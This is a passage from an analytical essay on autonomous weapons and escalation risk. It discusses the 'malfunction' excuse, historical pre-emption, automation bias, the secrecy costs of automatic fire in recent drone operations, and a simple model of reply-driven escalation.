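Leys's first invented crisis begins when a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian-Turkish border shoots down a Turkish military jet in Turkish airspace. Several prominent Turkish politicians are on board. The Russian military announces that it does not know why the battery fired, but suspects a malfunction in the autonomous targeting system. Nobody can check this. Turkey demands that the United States, its NATO ally, take military action, and American public opinion strongly favours Turkey.

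Washington could attack Russian forces in Syria and risk a war between nuclear powers, or it could refuse outright to help an ally whose aircraft has just been shot down. Russia's claim of a malfunction gives it a third option. American leaders can say that the attack may have been an accident, so no treaty or moral duty requires a military response, and call instead for international inspections and the withdrawal of air-defence batteries from the area. Leys argues that it may not matter whether the Russian account is true, because if no one is to blame, there is no one to retaliate against.

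A government that had ordered the attack would offer the same excuse. If the excuse works, it makes a deliberate attack less risky, and a state that wanted to test its rival could use it more than once. The excuse may also fail when it is true. Leys concedes that leaders may hold the weapon's owner responsible whatever the cause, and may retaliate to protect their credibility. Turkey has lost its politicians whether or not anyone ordered the attack. In Leys's South China Sea scenario, the same uncertainty about intent helps to start a war.

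The excuse of a malfunction is more useful if it is understood as a political tool. A government looking for a reason not to fight can use it without believing it, but it cannot persuade a government that wants to fight. In Leys's story, Washington is looking for such a reason and Turkey is not. The offer to withdraw the batteries is more convincing than the claim of an accident, because a state that had attacked on purpose would be giving up what it had gained. A second claim of malfunction a month later would convince very few people.

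Governments have always been able to blame a nervous crew or faulty equipment, so autonomy only makes an old excuse more plausible. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the closest real cases, but they happened between friendly forces, where nobody had reason to suspect an attack. Between rivals, the accused state would need proof. Leys mentions a proposal by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, for a "black box" that records why an autonomous weapon acted as it did. The battery in his story is undamaged, so Russia could open its records to inspectors. But that would show NATO how the battery chooses its targets, which could help an air force get past it.

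## The case that political choices matter more than speed

The excuse of a malfunction helps only a government that already wants a way out of a war. Some scholars think political aims matter this much in most crises. They argue that weapons change how people fight, but that leaders start and widen wars because of their aims, their fears and the way their armed forces work. On this view, speed matters mainly through the decisions people make, such as which machines may fire without permission and whether to treat a lost radar as an act of war.

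### How often leaders strike first out of fear

Fast machines may make leaders more afraid of a surprise attack, but Dan Reiter, an American political scientist, found that this fear has rarely led to war. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), he judged that only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 began as pre-emptive attacks: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

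A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the enemy is about to strike, and preventively when it expects to fight sooner or later and would rather do so before the enemy grows stronger. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated that the two kinds made up 29 percent of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997, or about 23 wars. He could not separate them because his data do not show how close the danger was. He also used a rough test, counting any war in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. But if his estimate and Reiter's are both roughly right, most leaders who struck out of fear were worried about the coming years. A rival's plan to build autonomous weapons might add to that worry, but a machine's ability to fire in half a second would not matter much.

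Pre-emption means choosing a certain war to avoid an attack that is only probable. According to *Striking First* (2003), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, leaders can rarely tell whether an enemy is mobilising to attack or as a nervous precaution. Even in 1967, which the essay treats as the one clearly justified case, the speed of weapons was only part of the pressure on Israel, which had called up its reservists and could not keep them from their jobs for long without risking economic collapse.

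Reiter also stressed the political damage of striking first, because a state that attacks first looks like the aggressor. In October 1973 Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, turned down a proposal to strike before an expected Arab attack, partly to keep American support. In the earlier first-strike calculation, a country with fast machines lost 40 by striking first and 200 by being struck first, so the threshold was 20 percent. If looking like the aggressor adds 30 to the loss from striking first, that loss becomes 70 and the threshold rises to 35 percent. Leaders who put the danger at 23.5 percent would now wait. Without the fast machines, the same political damage would have put the threshold at 70 percent, so speed still halves it.

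Reiter's list has only three entries, but one of them is the First World War. It also leaves out crises that ended peacefully, however close they came to war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American nuclear forces were on hair-trigger alert. If one side had struck first out of fear, the list would have grown by only one entry, however destructive the war.

### Timetables and choices in 1914

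Of Reiter's cases, the First World War gives the strongest support to the view that speed matters. European armies depended on reservists, whom they had to call up and send to the frontier by rail. An army that started several days late might meet a complete enemy force with only part of its own, so once one power began to mobilise, the others felt they had to follow. Germany's plan also required an attack on Belgium as soon as mobilisation started. Like a delegated reaction, a mobilisation timetable was a decision that people had made in advance and could not easily adapt to the crisis.

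Marc Trachtenberg, an American historian, disputed the idea that the timetables had left leaders no choice. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (winter 1990–91), he argued that political leaders had not lost control to their generals and knew that general mobilisation meant war. Russia's leaders ordered mobilisation on 30 July because they already thought they had little chance of avoiding war with Germany.

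Other evidence makes their choice look less free. On 24 and 25 July Russian ministers authorised the first preparations without knowing that Germany's plan combined mobilisation with an immediate attack, which Germany had kept secret to preserve surprise. Mistaken reports that Germany was mobilising then helped prompt the Russian order. Russia's leaders may have knowingly chosen war on 30 July, but they reached that point partly through ignorance. A secret rule in a drone's software could mislead a rival's ministers in a similar way.

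The belief that attacking early would bring an advantage was mistaken. Van Evera (1984) describes how Europeans before the First World War increasingly expected attackers to win short, decisive wars, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways were giving defenders a large and growing advantage. This supports the political view, since the pressure to attack came from a widely shared error and not from what the weapons could do. Fast machines could still be dangerous, because leaders could be just as wrong about them.

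Beliefs about how wars start can also make leaders more careful. The historian Barbara Tuchman popularised the idea that inflexible timetables helped cause an accidental war in 1914. The National Interest's *The Great War* considers her interpretation mistaken and reports that historians now give more weight to the rival view, which blamed Germany. But it credits her book with considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so the book may have helped leaders avoid a war even though its account of the earlier one is doubtful.

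### Cold War weapons and the plans behind them

Caitlin Talmadge, an American specialist in nuclear strategy, studied Cold War weapons in *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks* (2019). The evidence suggested to her that new technology only enables escalation decisions that have other causes, rather than making wars escalate by itself. A new weapon may be necessary for a dangerous plan, but it is rarely sufficient. Governments adopt such plans for political and strategic reasons, and may seek out the weapon because the plan requires it.

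Trinkunas and Lin report in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the historian Francis Gavin thinks the United States never truly accepted that an enemy's nuclear weapons should deter it, and that its war plans reflected an ambition to make nuclear war winnable. A government with that ambition will want missiles accurate enough to destroy enemy launchers, while one that only wants to be able to retaliate has less use for such accuracy.

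The war in Ukraine offers some recent support. It has involved drones, hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks, none of which had contributed to nuclear escalation by early 2026. The nuclear alarm of 2022 came from a political decision early in the war, when Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special footing. Many observers took this as a warning to NATO to stay out. Washington kept sending weapons but made clearer which ones it would withhold.

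In all these cases, people decided whether to escalate, so technology could hardly have been sufficient by itself. No war in Reiter's list, or in Talmadge's Cold War evidence, involved machines that could return each other's fire within seconds. A flash war might be the first conflict to escalate without anyone ordering it. The historical record offers little evidence of how likely that is, although governments would first have to permit the machines to fire.

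### Who would give the machines permission?

Horowitz thinks leaders would be reluctant to give that permission where nuclear weapons are involved. He oversaw policy on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, so he knows how the US military makes these choices, though he may also be inclined to trust it. He argues in his spring 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review* that many of the frightening scenarios require leaders to act against their own interests.

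Officers have good reason to reject a system that attacks in response to false alarms, and the difficulty of fully testing AI has been a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation. In 2016, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command said he wanted a person in the loop on the B-21 bomber, then in development, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons.

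Horowitz also doubts that speed gives an attacker as much as pessimists fear. To disarm an enemy that keeps its missiles on trucks, an attacker would have to find all the trucks at once despite the enemy's efforts to hide them, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. He adds that governments already plan for losing a conventional war, since that is when they might use nuclear weapons. This is not very reassuring, because under such a plan a faster defeat brings the possible use of nuclear weapons closer.

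Horowitz concedes that Russia is a large exception. Putin announced in 2018 that Russia was developing an unmanned underwater vehicle with a massive nuclear warhead. The weapon, called Poseidon, could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast, though experts dispute how close it is to deployment. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest to its sense of conventional inferiority to the United States, which makes it depend more on nuclear weapons. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may also be tempted by automation because they see their nuclear forces as highly vulnerable. Horowitz and his co-authors argued in 2019 that the less a state trusts its second-strike force, the more risk it is likely to accept.

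Dictators may also want to automate because they distrust their own soldiers. Anyone between the leader and the missiles might refuse an order to launch, and software would remove some of those people. Horowitz therefore expects that authoritarian governments might accept more risk with AI in their nuclear forces. He expects the wish to keep control to make leaders cautious, but it could make an insecure dictator take more risk.

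Technology can also create the insecurity that makes automation attractive. If American drones and software became better at finding North Korean launchers, North Korea's leaders could lose confidence in their ability to retaliate and automate their response, even if their political aims had not changed. Horowitz lists this loss of confidence as one way AI could undermine stability. His argument is therefore less opposed to the fear of speed than it first appears, since a state's confidence in its second strike depends partly on what the other side's machines can do. He also calls the link between insecurity and automation an empirical question, but it is hard to test because very few states have nuclear weapons.

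### Too much trust, then too little

An army's interests guide it well only if it knows what its machines can do. Horowitz expects armies' judgement of their machines to change with experience. When a technology is new, people often think it works better than it does and, like the Patriot crews of 2003, stop checking its output, a habit psychologists call automation bias. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the aid did better. People with it missed events that it had not flagged, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

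Accidents and disappointments then make people distrust the technology, often while engineers are still improving it. Horowitz calls this a trust gap. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones that were already mature, which probably hurt their army's performance. More recently, a survey suggested that soldiers who needed air support preferred aircraft with pilots to drones of identical ability. In a nuclear crisis, officers who distrusted a good system could ignore it when it correctly identified an alarm as false. After enough experience, expectations should match performance, a stage Horowitz calls calibration.

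He thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. If AI improved very fast, accidents would become rarer, and if it improved very slowly, militaries would not think it ready to use. The greatest risk comes when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy systems that are still unreliable. His main remedy is training, since people who know little about AI tend to overrate it, and he also favours agreements between rivals. He sees some value in people trusting missile-warning software slightly less than it deserves, to guard against automation bias.

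Horowitz presents this sequence as a simplified model, and accidents can send users back to an earlier stage. The model works best for tools that fail often enough for people to learn from the failures. A drone pilot in Ukraine can see within a week how often a targeting program picks the wrong object. The crew of a nuclear-warning system gets no such feedback and might go on trusting it too much or too little for decades. The two sides in a conflict may also differ, with a cautious general facing an overconfident one.

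### Risks that armed forces have accepted before

Militaries have adopted dangerous arrangements even when they understood the danger. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union both secretly adopted launch on warning, because each feared that the other could destroy its missiles in a surprise attack. Armed forces also still use computer networks with well-known security flaws. Horowitz replies that such a network works well unless somebody hacks it, whereas an AI system could also fail because its training data is poor or people use it for the wrong task. Those added risks should make officers more suspicious of AI. But an AI system can pass every test that resembles its training and fail in a situation its designers did not foresee, so officers may not know they are choosing an unsafe one.

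Launch on warning fits Horowitz's claim that insecure states take more risks. It fits less well with the idea that leaders protect their freedom to decide. Both governments kept a person in charge of the launch order, but out of fear they adopted a policy that left that person only minutes to decide.

Trinkunas and Lin object more broadly that strategists cannot presume leaders will act rationally. They cite psychological findings that people under severe time pressure rely on mental shortcuts, and add that leaders may also be old, exhausted or mentally unwell. Horowitz accepts that speed encourages hasty judgement. The effects of speed and politics are hard to separate here, because a president with five minutes to decide may choose differently than with five days.

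Defenders of the political view can reply that the most important choices come much earlier. A cabinet can spend months in peacetime deciding which machines may fire and under what conditions. But if a war goes badly in its first hours, the same ministers may have to decide whether to lift those conditions while communications are failing and they cannot check the reports they receive.

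## Does an automatic attack reveal what a mission needs to hide?

A headquarters that writes rules for its machines in peacetime must decide when a hidden machine may shoot. Letting the machine shoot to protect itself can easily defeat its mission by giving away its position. Soldiers knew this problem long before drones existed.

In *Army of None*, Scharre describes a patrol from his time as an American sniper in Afghanistan in the spring of 2004. His team climbed all night to a rock outcrop near the Pakistani border to watch routes that Taliban fighters might be using. Soon after dawn, a farmer noticed their heads above the rocks. They stayed and kept counting the traffic in the valley. Then a girl of five or six walked around them with two goats, reporting their position over a radio, and Taliban fighters followed. The team saw the fighters first and opened fire. The noise brought the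 whole village out and alerted "everyone within a dozen miles". An unfriendly crowd grew below the rocks, and the squad leader called for a force to get the team out.

A farmer, a girl and a band of fighters already knew about the team before the firefight. It had kept working after the farmer saw it, but it could not continue once the whole valley knew. It lost only that day because the soldiers planned to move to a better position after dark, whereas a team with no second hilltop would have lost the mission.

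Scharre tells the story to make a moral point. The girl was spotting for the enemy, so the laws of war would have allowed the team to shoot her. Nobody suggested shooting her, but he thinks a machine programmed to kill lawful combatants would have attacked her. Such a machine would also have fired sooner, alerting the village before any fighter had come up the mountain.

### What an enemy can learn from a shot

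An enemy who is attacked learns at least that somebody is there. Often he also learns where, because gunfire has a direction and a missile leaves a trail. The weapon may show how the attacker got in. If a drone can fly only a few kilometres, somebody must have launched it nearby. The choice of target can even reveal what the attacker's sensors can see. When a missile hits a truck under a camouflage net at night, the enemy learns that his nets don't hide trucks from those sensors.

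Allied commanders in the Second World War knew the routes of many Axis convoys in the Mediterranean from decrypted messages, and they took great care not to reveal this when they attacked. Before attacking a convoy, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to fly within sight of it, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft and keep trusting their codes.

Revealing a team's position helps the enemy only until the team moves, but revealing its method can help them for years, because guards who have found a weapon in a lorry will keep searching lorries.

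Planners compare what a strike achieves with what it discloses, and they call this comparison intelligence gain and loss. If an army bombs an enemy headquarters while listening to its radio traffic, it kills some officers but loses the reports. Under the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American military's joint doctrine for choosing targets, a commander should consider "intelligence gained or lost" before deciding to attack. Intelligence agencies can raise concerns when they vet a proposed target, and again later, especially if much time has passed. Staff can also put a legitimate target on a restricted list, which bars certain kinds of attack without clearance. The doctrine's example is the enemy's mobile-phone towers, which one's own side may also be using.

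An earlier American manual, from 2016, went into more detail. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, it called for a written statement of intelligence gain and loss before the agencies vetted a target. Planners also had to say how the adversary was likely to react to losing the target.

These safeguards are less strict than they sound. Under the 2018 edition, which the Pentagon has since revised, vetting is optional and the commander can proceed despite the agencies' doubts. When a target turns up during an operation, staff may know much less about it before they attack. Still, somebody who knows what else is going on has a chance to object.

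With a delegated reaction, nobody can do that weighing at the moment of firing. The officer who wrote the coastal drone's rule could have done it beforehand, for instance by telling the drone to leave all radars alone on this flight, but only for radars in general. If a technician inside that station had begun passing information to the drone's owners an hour before the strike, a planner with a telephone might have heard about it in time to call off the attack, but the drone would have destroyed its own side's source.

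### Attacks that people chose to reveal

In 2025 at least two governments each deliberately used up a hidden network in a single large attack. On 1 June Ukraine launched small drones from lorries parked near Russian bomber bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the border. The preparation took more than a year and a half, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025*. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, reports that local drivers who did not know their cargo brought the lorries to within 5 to 10 kilometres of the bases. The roofs of the wooden cabins on the trailers then opened by remote control, the drones flew out, and the trailers self-destructed.

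Ukraine's security service says that 117 drones damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's SBU releases fresh video of Operation Spiderweb, teases 'new surprises'* (2025). Using open sources, Federico Borsari counted at least 22 in CEPA's *Ukraine Attack*, which is still a heavy loss because Russia no longer builds these types.

The attack showed Russia that distant bases were within reach and that any lorry might be a launcher. Kyiv wanted Moscow to know that the bases were within reach. The security service lists shattering Russia's illusion of security among the operation's aims, and it published a video of the attack ten days later. But the attack also made the method much harder to use again. Russian investigators questioned the drivers, opened a terrorism case against the registered owner of the lorries and began looking for him, according to Novyny.LIVE's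 *Operation Spiderweb*. The explosions left them less to examine.

Peace talks resumed straight after the attack, and Moscow's position did not change. Borsari expected tighter security inside Russia. Five days later Russia presented a large missile and drone attack as its response to Kyiv's "terrorist acts". Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for three years by then, so it is hard to say how much the lorry attack contributed to the bombing.

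People chose the targets. Planners marked fuel tanks and other weak points beforehand, and pilots in Ukraine watched live video and steered the drones toward them using Russia's own mobile-phone network. An open-source autopilot handled parts of the flight, which helped to hide the attack because Russia had fewer control signals to detect. RBC-Ukraine's *SBU unveils new details of strike* (2025) reported that Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the security service, said artificial intelligence was part of the system, but Borsari found no direct evidence that software had guided the final approach.

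If each lorry had instead carried a standing order to launch as soon as its cameras recognised a bomber, the first to arrive would have damaged a few aircraft and alerted every other base while the remaining lorries were still on the road. The operation depended on every weapon holding fire, even when it had a good target, until someone ordered the attack.

Twelve days later, Israel launched a similar attack from inside Iran. Its intelligence service, the Mossad, had recruited about 70 commandos in Iran and neighbouring countries, and at 3 a.m. on 13 June they attacked air-defence batteries and missile launchers with drones and missiles. Ten present and former Israeli intelligence officials described the operation to ProPublica. Truck drivers had unknowingly brought the parts into Iran, and agents had stored such equipment in safe houses, sometimes for years. FDD's *Israel's Mossad Smuggled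 Drone Parts Ahead of 'Operation Rising Lion'* (2025) mentions parts for hundreds of quadcopters, some of which travelled in suitcases.

An Israeli official told ProPublica that the teams had destroyed every battery on their list, and the air force then bombed Iran for days without losing a piloted aircraft. Iran sent more than 100 drones towards Israel about six hours after the first strikes, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025), but its missiles came later. Israeli analysts think Tehran held the missiles back because one team had hit a launcher and Tehran feared that more attackers might be waiting near the others. If they are right, exposing the teams' presence itself helped Israel, because Iran then knew there were enemies inside the country but not how many.

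How much the network lost because of the attack is much less clear. Iranian media claimed that Iran had captured 700 "mercenaries" and discovered several drone workshops, according to The National's *Iran says it captured 700 'mercenaries' working for Israel during war* (2025). A spokesman for the Iranian armed forces later spoke of about 2,000 arrested agents and said that rebuilding such a network "requires years of time and cost" (The Washington Times, 2025). But his count began several months before the war, so many of those arrests cannot have resulted from the attack.

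Iran's police gave a far larger figure of 21,000 suspects arrested, but suspected just over 260 of them of spying, according to Ynetnews' *Iran says it arrested 21,000 suspects during the war against Israel*. They also set up more than 1,000 checkpoints. The head of the judiciary said that courts had cleared and freed many of about 2,000 people in custody, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Reports 21,000 Arrests During June War With Israel*. Even convictions are a poor guide to who was spying. Iran hanged more people for alleged spying in 2026, and rights groups cited in *Iran Has Carried Out Nearly 30 Political Executions* condemned the trials.

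Israeli officials say the teams left nothing of value behind. Both governments have reasons to distort the truth. The arrests probably did more harm to Iranians with no connection to the Mossad than to the people who fired the drones.

The drones apparently did not choose their own targets here either. Most of the teams worked from a list the Israeli air force had supplied and stayed in touch with planners who could change the plan.

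The CIA's strike in Venezuela is the least documented of the three attacks. On 24 December 2025 a drone hit a dock that American officials believed a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua, was using. A government official said that nobody was there and nobody died (The Intercept, *CIA Was Behind Venezuela Drone Strike, Source Says*, 2025). *CIA behind strike at Venezuelan dock* (Associated Press, 2025) cites two other anonymous sources who confirmed the agency's role.

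Most of what became public about the attack came from people talking about it. President Trump began describing it publicly within two days, before reporters had identified the CIA as responsible. Neither report reveals where the drone took off, how the agency found the dock or how much the drone did by itself, so any network behind the strike seems to have stayed hidden. Venezuela's response offers little evidence, because ten days later American forces attacked Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro.

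### When the enemy chooses the moment

Ukraine and Israel picked their own time to be discovered. An adversary can also pick it for them, by provoking a shot.

In June 1982, during its invasion of Lebanon, Israel wanted to destroy the Syrian anti-aircraft missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley. A battery is hard to find while its radar is off, so Israel sent drones that looked like attacking aircraft on Syrian screens. The Syrian crews, doing their job as they understood it, switched on their radars and fired. This exposed the batteries and used up missiles, so the crews needed time to reload when the real aircraft arrived. Israeli missiles and bombers destroyed most of the 19 batteries by the end of the first day.

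Azerbaijan used a cheaper version in the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020. It converted some An-2s, Soviet biplanes from the 1940s, to fly without pilots and sent them towards Armenian positions. When air-defence units fired at the biplanes, they revealed their locations to modern drones watching from above, which then attacked them. In May 2025, India suggested that Pakistan had sent hundreds of drones partly to test Indian air defences.

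People were at the controls in the Bekaa and, as far as anybody has reported, in Nagorno-Karabakh, so automation was not to blame. These cases still matter for automatic rules, because a rule that always produces the same response to the same signal gives the enemy a way to trigger it. A Syrian lieutenant who had seen one battery destroyed after firing at a decoy could have told the next crew to wait. Twenty batteries running the same software would all fire at the same decoy, and would do so again the next day unless somebody had changed the program. Better software might recognise a decoy that would fool a frightened crew, but the enemy can keep trying cheap decoys until one works.

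The trick also works on a hidden attacker. Suppose the coastal country suspects that drones visit at night and shoot at radars. It could put a few cheap transmitters that imitate tracking radars on empty beaches. If one blows up, the country has confirmed its suspicion and lost only a transmitter.

### Putting numbers on the choice

Suppose that staying hidden is worth 50 to the commander of the coastal drone, that hitting a radar is worth 15, and that the drone's missile hits 80 percent of the time. Firing then gains 0.8 × 15 = 12 on average. If the shot exposes the drone with probability q, the average loss is 50q. The drone should hold fire unless 50q is less than 12, which means q is below 24 percent.

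That condition is demanding because the drone would have to destroy radars on a quiet coast and avoid suspicion more than three times out of four.

In the middle of a war, with drones constantly overhead, the enemy learns very little from one more explosion, and staying hidden might be worth only 5. Firing is then worthwhile even if exposure is certain. So the same rule can be right in wartime and badly wrong in a tense peace. Unless someone changes the setting when the situation changes, the drone will keep using the old one.

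The value of secrecy can also rise or fall during a single flight, depending on the mission. An ambush needs secrecy only until it begins. A recording of radar signals loses much of its value once the radars' owner learns about it and changes the signals, so secrecy matters more in the coastal drone's last hour over the coast than in its first. A commander who let the drone shoot because it had nearly finished would waste much of the night's work.

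All this assumes that the drone has found a real radar. Suppose the software also fires at 5 percent of the harmless things it examines, such as the navigation radar of a fishing boat. The chance that it leaves 20 of them in a row alone is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the chance that it fires at least once is about 64 percent. A false shot may kill a fishing crew, and it gains the commander nothing, so it isn't worthwhile however low the chance of exposure.

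To bring that 64 percent below 10 percent, the error rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about half a percent, and lower still on a busy coast, which has far more than 20 boats. The calculation treats each mistake as independent, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. If it confuses one common type of boat radar with a military one, it may fire at every boat that carries that type and never at any other. That raises the chance of a mission with no false shots above 36 percent, but it also means that a first false shot will probably be followed by others.

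Nobody can measure the 50 or the 15. A human planner would have to guess them for only one radar on one night, but the person who writes the drone's rule has to guess them for every radar and boat the drone may meet.

### Weapons that have to stay silent

An underwater vehicle usually cannot consult its planner, because radio carries poorly through seawater. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) distinguishes whether communication is possible from whether it is desirable. Better equipment may gradually make communication possible, but it would still be risky, since an enemy could try to detect, jam or interfere with any transmission. Yet a vehicle that keeps silent cannot report its condition or learn that its orders have changed, as happened to the submersibles in Leys's ceasefire. UNIDIR concluded that the most useful quality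 of these machines is also the most worrying.

Asking a person for permission takes time in the air, and at sea it can also expose the vehicle. An uncrewed submarine that surfaces to send a message quickly loses its stealth, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Tests Out Drone Boats for Maintaining Comms with Submersibles*. A British trial aims to avoid this by using four-foot sailing drones that drift above the submarine and listen for its acoustic signals. The drones reveal nothing by listening, but the submarine still has to make a sound that others might hear.

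Most undersea drones have surveyed the seabed, looked for mines or gathered intelligence, so the question of when they may shoot had hardly arisen until now. On 13 September 2026 the British uncrewed submarine XV Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 exercise torpedo off Scotland, the first launch of that weapon from an uncrewed vessel, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. and UK navies successfully launch 3,700-pound submarine-sinking torpedo* (2026). Excalibur can run by itself or under remote control, but the exercise tested the launch, not a machine's decision to shoot.

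An American prototype may come closer to that. New Atlas' *Unmanned undersea vehicle demoes launch capability* reports that HADALUS, a 34-foot vehicle made by the defence company Raytheon and a partner, detected a target, found it again and acted against it in a single mission while staying stealthy. The maker's description leaves unclear what acting against the target involved and whether the vehicle would have stayed hidden after a real explosion.

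Some weapons have long attacked automatically. The Mark 60 Captor is a torpedo moored in deep water that launches itself, without human involvement, when it detects a submarine with the right sound. Firing doesn't compromise any other mission, because the Captor has none. It does reveal the minefield, but that may even help the navy that laid it, if enemy submarines then avoid the area. An uncrewed submarine that has spent three weeks recording the sounds of another navy's ships may carry the same torpedo, but firing it could expose the recording mission.

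Ukraine chose to publicize the best-known attack with an underwater drone. In December 2025 its security service said that a Sub Sea Baby drone had critically damaged a Russian Kilo-class submarine in the port of Novorossiysk. Russia acknowledged the attack but said that no vessel had been damaged, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *First ever underwater drone strike on Russian submarine carried out by Ukraine* (2025). Russia learned something from the attack whether or not it damaged the submarine. The Russian fleet had treated the port as a relative safe haven, which The War Zone's *Ukraine Claims World's First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* expected to change if the drone was really the weapon. Ukraine has published little about how the drone finds its target.

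An undersea vehicle can also be exposed without firing. In September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have captured two American vehicles, a Dive-LD and a Remus 600, in the Strait of Hormuz. O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, notes that Tehran may try to copy them, as it has copied captured weapons before.

It is hard to predict how a government will respond to such a discovery. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, expects uncrewed vessels to be attractive for harmful acts short of open war because they are stealthy and put no crew at risk. She thinks a state that misjudges its target's response could set off a fight it did not expect, but she stresses that this is a hypothesis and that escalation is not certain. The misjudgement is more serious if the vehicle is armed. A navy that finds a foreign survey drone in its waters has discovered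 spying, but if the drone has just sunk a patrol boat, the navy has to consider whether a war has begun.

### Telling a machine to hold fire

Commanders can address most of these concerns by ordering a hidden machine never to shoot, or by sending it without weapons. If the coastal drone had flown without its missile, the radar's owner might never have known about the flight.

As with the robot on the disputed border, waiting puts only the machine at risk. Scharre's team, whose own lives were at risk, could hardly have kept quiet to protect its observation post when the Taliban came up the mountain.

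Holding fire still carries a risk when the enemy attacks. A drone that is shot down exposes the mission just as shooting does, and its owner loses the drone too. Suppose the coastal drone is worth 10, and let r be the probability that the defenders will bring it down if it does nothing. Holding fire then loses 60r on average, 50 for the lost secrecy and 10 for the drone. Suppose also that firing would save the drone but that a destroyed radar reveals the mission nine times in ten. Firing then loses 0.9 × 50 = 45 on average, less the 12 that the shot gains, which leaves 33. The drone should therefore shoot only if 60r is above 33, which means a chance of more than 55 percent that it will be shot down if it holds fire.

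With the original rule, to attack any radar that began tracking the drone, the commander in effect treated tracking as proof that the defenders would fire and succeed, but radars track many things that nobody shoots at. A commander could use a stricter trigger, such as a missile already on its way, but by then attacking the radar may be too late. The drone could also turn away, dive or switch off its own transmitters, all of which reveal less than firing a missile.

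If capture is the main worry, designers can make the machine destroy itself, as Ukraine's trailers did. This hides how the mission worked better than it hides that the machine was there, since the other side still finds debris. The government that sent the machine can sometimes stay silent about the debris or blame an accident, but that is harder when its drone has killed somebody.

If undersea drones did not resist, a rival could collect them with a net and a fishing boat, just as it could sink patrol boats that did not resist. Hiding can also limit what a system does. During NATO's 78-day bombing campaign in 1999, Serbian air-defence crews saved many of their mobile batteries by keeping their radars off for long periods, but this also kept the batteries from doing much of their job. They shot down only two piloted aircraft, and the bombing went on.

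A standing order to hold fire may also be wrong once a war starts. A vehicle watching a harbour might detect missile submarines leaving in the first hour, when its owner would willingly give up its cover to stop them. The owner can plan for this without requiring the vehicle to transmit. Navies already send short orders to submerged submarines by very low frequency radio, which reaches some way below the surface and needs no reply. A coded message of a few characters would be enough to switch a vehicle from holding fire to shooting, perhaps within limits of time and area that the law may require anyway.

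Someone then has to decide what the vehicle does when it receives no signal. Continuing to hold fire protects the mission in peacetime, when silence probably means a broken antenna. But a navy that expects to lose its transmitters at the start of a war will be tempted to have the vehicle attack when the signal stops, and then a storm that knocked out a mast on shore could start the attack.

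## Can automated systems escalate before people can stop them?

A storm that set off one undersea vehicle would cause one attack. That attack would lead to a flash war only if the other side's machines hit back, each reply drew a larger one, and all of this happened before anyone could switch the machines off. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* reports a recent warning of this kind from David Petraeus, a retired American general, and a co-author. They think that when one side's systems attack at machine speed, the other side's automatic defences may respond in kind, and the fight could change for both sides within minutes.

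The warning combines two claims: that machines can drive each other to larger and larger attacks, and that their supervisors will be too slow to intervene. Either could be true without the other. Two programs might escalate slowly enough for an officer to stop them, or an exchange might move too fast for an officer to stop but subside on its own.

### A model of repeated replies

Suppose each side answers an attack with one r times as large. If the first attack has size 1, the nth reply has size rⁿ. If r is 0.8, the tenth reply is about a tenth as large as the first attack, the thirtieth is about a thousandth as large, and all the attacks together never total more than 1/(1 − 0.8), or five times the first. If r is 1.2, the attacks double in size about every four replies, and the thirtieth reply is 1.2³⁰, or about 237, times as large as the first attack.

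Sensor errors can push r above 1 even if neither army programs its drones to be aggressive. Suppose both armies tell their drones to fire one shot for each shot they detect. If the sensors count 12 shots for every 10 the enemy fires, r is 1.2, and if they count only eight, r is 0.8. Engineers can measure their own sensors' errors on a test range, but the enemy's sensors are secret and a real battle is more confusing than a range, so neither army can be sure in advance whether r would be above or below 1.

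The two sides may follow different rules, in which case the product of their two values determines whether the exchange grows or shrinks. If one side replies with 1.5 times what it received and the other with 0.6 times, every pair of replies multiplies the attack by 0.9, and the exchange dies out. A cautious army can therefore end a fight with an aggressive one, although it will take more damage than it inflicts while the fight lasts.

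The model is a simple relative of Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races. In his version, each state arms in response to the other's weapons and slows down because of the cost, and the race settles if the product of the two slowing effects is greater than the product of the two reactions. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag to the equations and looks for the conditions under which the rivalry still settles. In the simpler model of replies, a lag changes how many attacks fit into the time before somebody intervenes, but not whether the attacks grow.

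Most automatic weapons in service have an r of zero. A ship's gun that shoots down a missile does no damage to the ship that launched the missile, so that ship has no attack to respond to. This helps explain how navies have used such guns for decades without a known flash war. Weapons that automatically fire back at the source of an attack are more worrying.

### Decision speed and weapon speed

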